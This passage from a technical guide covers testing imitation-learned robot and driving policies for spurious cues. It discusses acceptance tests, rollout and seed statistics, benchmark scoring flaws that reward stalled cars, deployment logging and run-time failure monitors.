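| The policy overuses a cue that has a proper use | Limit what it can take from the cue, with an adversary or an added prediction task | Rollouts don't improve, or the policy stops responding to changes that should matter, such as its own speed |
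| The expert can identify the right cue, but the policy uses another | Add gaze data or marked objects | The policy's activity centers on the right object, but changing the spurious cue still changes its action |
| The cue and the action always occur together in the data | Record the missing combinations or edit the images | The policy still fails on the missing combinations, or edited images disrupt it in familiar scenes |
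| The policy drifts into states the expert never showed | Collect expert corrections, or train in a simulator | The policy still fails immediately when restarted from one of the expert's own states |
| The expert acts on information the policy lacks | Add a sensor, or restrict the expert's view as Nguyen and colleagues did | The expert still acts differently in situations that look identical to the policy |

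## Checking the corrected policy before and after release

A correction can stop the behavior that first worried the developers without making the policy act for the right reasons. To catch this, an acceptance test needs four parts:

1. Repeat the intervention that exposed the cue, along with the mirror test that changes the real cause.
2. Run the same kind of intervention on other cues that the policy could easily use.
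3. Let the policy act in combinations of cue and cause that are absent from its training data.
4. Check that its ordinary performance and its ability to recover from trouble have not suffered.

The developer should set the pass marks in advance. For the robot with the red and blue trays, a reasonable mark requires the whole 95% interval for the tray's effect to lie between −0.1 and 0.1. If the corrected arm reaches to the correct side in 96% of rollouts whatever the tray's color, 50 rollouts in each of the four combinations give a margin of about ±0.05, which is narrow enough.

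The second part should start with the cues that are easiest to learn, which Tong and colleagues call "highly available". *PerturBot* (2026) introduces *GroundFscore*, a measure that can help with screening by estimating how heavily a policy relies on easily decoded inputs. It needs no rollouts, so a developer can compute it for every saved version of the network. Rollouts are still necessary to show how feedback affects a cue.

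In the third part, a combination no longer counts as new if the correction added it to the training data. If the developer recorded extra demonstrations with the target on the right of a red tray, the test needs a different combination, such as one with a new tray color or target position.

The fourth part should include every task the policy has to perform because, as Gerigk and colleagues point out, permanently removing an input may take away information that other tasks need. Some rollouts should also start away from the expert's path, since the repair in *LEAD* increased route deviations.

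Held-out loss can't replace any of these tests. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, studied a low-cost arm that had to put a green ball in a basket. A diffusion policy trained on the original demonstrations never left its rest pose in 96% of rollouts. Each demonstration began with a pause before the operator moved, typically 2.8 seconds long, and Cowling compares the fault to the inertia problem. Trimming the pauses and retraining raised success from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70, but the held-out scores looked slightly worse. (The trimmed and untrimmed held-out sets contain different frames, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.)

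The trimmed policies still failed to start in 9% of rollouts. Cowling recommends reporting failures to start separately from the success rate among rollouts that did start. A developer can then see whether the original fault persists or the policy now fails for another reason.

### When a repair moves reliance to another cue

Suppose that in the demonstrations, a lamp always stood on the same side as the block, so both the lamp and the trays were clues to the block's position. The developer recolors the trays at random, retrains the policy, and measures each effect again.

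| Effect on the share of leftward reaches (invented data) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tray color | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Lamp position | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Target position | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| All three changed together | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The policy now passes the tray test, and it still reaches to the correct side in 96% of scenes like the demonstrations. But it has learned to follow the lamp. A developer who hadn't considered the lamp could still notice the problem, because the tray and the target together account for only 0.22 of a total effect of 0.92. Effects don't always add up as exactly as they do here, but a gap of 0.70 is a good reason to look for another cue.

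Published experiments that measure reliance on several cues before and after a repair are hard to find. The closest case is in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), which describes an experimental driving policy that NVIDIA tested on public roads. To teach the policy to return to the lane center, the engineers trained it on camera images that software had shifted and rotated. The software assumed flat ground, so it distorted lampposts and other upright objects. The distortion revealed how far the image had been shifted, and therefore which way to steer.

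NVIDIA's simulator used the same software to turn recorded drives into closed-loop tests. In mid-2019 the policy's simulated distance between failures kept increasing while its driving on real roads became less stable. The engineers got a hint of the cause when networks trained only to stay in their lane made perfect lane changes in the simulator. The human driver had changed lanes in those recordings, and the networks were following the driver's path, where the images were least distorted.

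To test this explanation, the team drove the same New Jersey highway twice, once near the left edge of the lane and once near the right. A policy that follows the road should keep to the center in simulations built from either recording, while one that follows the distortion should drift toward the human's side. The team scored the difference as

½ · |(y_L − ȳ)/h_L + (y_R − ȳ)/h_R| × 100%.

Here y_L and y_R are the policy's average distances from the lane center in the two simulations, ȳ is their mean, and h_L and h_R are the human's distances. Distances to the right are negative. If the human drove 1 m to either side and the policy 0.5 m to either side, the score is 50%. Subtracting ȳ avoids penalizing a policy that always drives a little too far left.

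Networks trained to reproduce the human's path often scored above 50%. The team then trained on hand-marked lane centers. Because human drivers wander around the center, the least distorted image no longer showed the correct path, and scores fell below 5%. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* reports excellent driving on the road afterwards but gives no figures. The case shows that a remedy for drift can create a spurious cue, but it doesn't show that the policy replaced one cue with another.

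### How many rollouts are enough

If a policy fails with probability p and the rollouts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n rollouts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If a policy has no failures in 60 rollouts, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 4.9%. A single failure in those 60 raises the bound to 7.7%, while 300 rollouts with no failures lower it to 1.0%. At 1.0%, an arm that picks up 1,000 objects a day could still drop or miss 10 of them.

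Rollouts are often less independent than they seem. If the 60 rollouts are ten repeats of six scenes, and the policy always does the same thing in the same scene, there are only six independent results and the bound rises to 39%. *MOVER* (2026) gives a similar warning about collision counts for driving planners, because consecutive observations come from the same scene. The bound also applies only to the kinds of scenes the developer sampled, so rollouts without failures in familiar combinations don't bound the failure rate in unfamiliar ones.

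A two-point drop in success rate after a correction may be noise, because the results of both the old and the corrected policy's tests vary by chance. When Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, tested the same network twice on the same ten ball placements, the results differed by 2 successes on average. Chance alone would give a difference of about 1.8 for a policy that succeeds half the time. In simulated kitchen tasks, *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that the random noise used to generate actions could shift the average success rate by 2–3% even after repeated runs of the same scenes.

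### Why one trained network is not enough

*Reverse to Advance* (2026) notes that an interval based on one policy's rollouts doesn't cover the variation between training runs. This variation matters because developers retrain whenever they add data, and the next network may rely on the cue that the last one didn't use.

Codevilla and colleagues trained the same driving policy twelve times in 2019, varying only the random seed, and estimated that success could change by up to 42%. Starting from a network already trained on ordinary photographs cut the variation from 23% to 4% in an empty town but barely reduced it in dense traffic. They also compared two networks. One hit other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop when there was no danger and ran out of time. A developer who had trained only the first might have concluded that the inertia problem was solved.

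In a newer experiment on the real arm, Cowling trained SmolVLA on the same 200 demonstrations with four seeds, and the arm started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of 10 rollouts. The networks' held-out errors differed by only about 1%. Across all amounts of data, SmolVLA's success varied between seeds by more than chance would explain (p = 0.04), while another policy, ACT, varied no more than expected by chance. The study covers one task on one arm.

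Other policies vary less between training seeds. In *HIVE-Bench* (2026), the standard deviation across three seeds was 0.18 to 1.74 percentage points, depending on the vision network. But those scores are averages over twelve tasks, and an average can stay steady while reliance on a particular cue changes, so the developer should run the cue test on every seed. If one training run in four learns to rely on the cue, there is a 42% chance that none of three seeds will do so, and a 3% chance that none of twelve will.

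Extra rollouts can't make up for having too few seeds. *Learned Bow Control on a Measured Bowed-String Model* (2026), which studies a policy that moves a simulated violin bow, explains that averaging over starting positions can't remove the effect of a seed that they all share. With K seeds and n rollouts per seed, the standard error of the average success rate is

√(s²/K + p(1 − p)/(Kn)),

where s is the spread between seeds and p is now the success rate. Suppose s is 10 percentage points and p is 90%. Then 300 rollouts of one network give a standard error of 10.1 points, while 60 rollouts of each of five networks give 4.8. If the developer releases the best of the five, that network needs fresh rollouts, because its high score may be partly luck.

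### Scores that favor a stationary policy

A correction for the inertia problem should make a stopped car set off again, so a score that improves when the car stands still is a misleading way to check it. In October 2026, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found this fault in Bench2Drive's comfort score, which is separate from its driving score.

Bench2Drive divides each drive into one-second segments and counts a segment as comfortable if the car's acceleration, jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes) and turning stay within limits based on human driving. Because of errors in the code, moving cars almost never met all these limits, while a stationary car always does. For example, the code used a rate of ten readings a second when CARLA records twenty, and it compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which made the rates about 57 times too large.

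Suppose two cars drive equally smoothly and each passes in 10% of the seconds in which it moves. One drives for 100 seconds and scores 10%. The other drives for 50 seconds, gets stuck for 50, and scores 55%. Across eight real policies, the correlation between comfort and time spent stationary was 0.97. Four of them show the pattern:

| Policy | Time stationary | Original comfort | Corrected comfort | Driving score |
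|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 47.6% | 45.95 | 37.21 | 46.18 |
| UniAD | 45.7% | 39.28 | 72.93 | 37.58 |
| TransFuser v6 | 19.8% | 19.58 | 29.20 | 94.47 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 7.1% | 7.75 | 50.28 | 87.17 |

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues fix the scoring code and divide the route into 100 segments of equal length instead of into seconds, so a stationary car gains nothing. The corrected score has a correlation of 0.06 with stationary time. They also propose using a controller that never replaces the policy's own steering and spacing target points as they were in training. The benchmark had placed UniAD's target points a median of 64.6 m ahead, compared with 4.9 m in training. With the new controller already in place, correcting the spacing raised UniAD's driving score on ten routes from 19.76 to 26.06 and VAD's from 52.49 to 59.32.

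Even the corrected comfort score may favor overly cautious driving. Across the eight policies, those that drove faster relative to surrounding traffic tended to be less comfortable (a correlation of −0.69, though from a small sample). UniAD had the lowest driving score but the second-highest corrected comfort score. Comfort should therefore be judged alongside speed and route completion.

Collision scores have a similar weakness, since a policy that often stalls can still score well. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the driving model that comma.ai ships in openpilot, its driver-assistance software. In HUGSIM, a simulator built from recordings of real streets, the model had the best collision score of the seven policies tested, 0.819, but completed only 21.7% of its routes because it often stalled. After the team adapted it to follow routes, it completed 53.5%, and its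 collision score fell to 0.771. The shipped model has no route input and can't turn at intersections, so these results don't show that it stalls in ordinary use.

### Recording and monitoring after release

To investigate a strange episode later, a developer needs more than a video of it. The log should contain:

- every input the policy received, including its history, instruction and route information
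- the versions of the network and software, and the random noise behind any sampled action
- the policy's output and, separately, the command that the controller sent to the motors
- any takeover by an operator, and what the operator did

Recording the policy's output separately from the command would show whether a controller had overridden the policy, as Bench2Drive's did. The log should also include ordinary episodes, because a cue that appears in every failure may also appear in every success. Labels need checking as well. Cowling recorded joint positions, commands and both camera views for all 1,340 test episodes, and comparing the operator's labels with the recordings led to 27 of them being corrected.

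The developer can then feed the recorded inputs back to the same network. If the network produces the same actions, the log is complete enough for testing, and the developer can next change the suspected cue in the recorded frames. A closed-loop test requires a simulator that can rebuild the scene. NVIDIA's simulator could recreate real failures from recordings, but only close to the recorded path.

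Some developers also run new software in "shadow mode", where it makes predictions without controlling anything. According to its release notes, *openpilot 0.9.9* tested a steering-delay estimator this way, and a later release was planned to use the estimates. A corrected policy could be tested the same way, but shadow mode is an open-loop test, so it may not reveal a cue that misleads the new policy only through feedback.

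A run-time monitor checks for failures while the policy is in control. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes one called Sentinel, which combines two checks. Many robot policies predict a sequence of h actions, carry out the first k, and then predict again, so successive predictions overlap for h − k steps. Sentinel measures how much the predictions differ over those steps and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold set from successful rollouts. It also uses a vision-language model to assess from video whether the robot is making progress. Together, the checks detected over 97% of failures by diffusion policies in simulated and real tasks.

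A causally confused policy can behave consistently. For example, an arm may move smoothly to where an object used to be. The progress check is more likely to catch this, though perhaps only after the gripper has closed without grasping the object. Agia notes that monitoring doesn't explain why a policy behaves as it does, and even MIND's lists of active features are only a starting point for tests. A monitor is mainly useful for stopping the robot and marking the recording for investigation.

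### What operators of deployed systems have published

Very little has been published on checking corrected policies before and after release. PilotNet, a research system rather than a product, is the clearest case in which engineers changed a suspected cue and measured the response of a policy that also drove on real roads.

comma.ai ran into the same kind of cue while developing a product. Its release notes for *openpilot 0.11* explain that policies trained in hand-coded simulators learn to cheat by using flaws in the simulated images, and that this risk had limited improvements to the driving model. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, describe the company's alternative, in which a neural network generates the simulated video. *openpilot 0.11* was the first release with a driving policy trained entirely this way. The company says a policy won't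 cheat as long as it is smaller than the simulator, but the release notes contain no test of that claim like NVIDIA's two recordings. They do report that users chose the fully learned speed control more often, which suggests that people preferred how it drove but doesn't show which cues it used.

Waymo, Wayve and the companies that sell learned robot arms do not appear to have published a comparable test, so outsiders can't tell whether spurious cues are rare in these products or just rarely reported.
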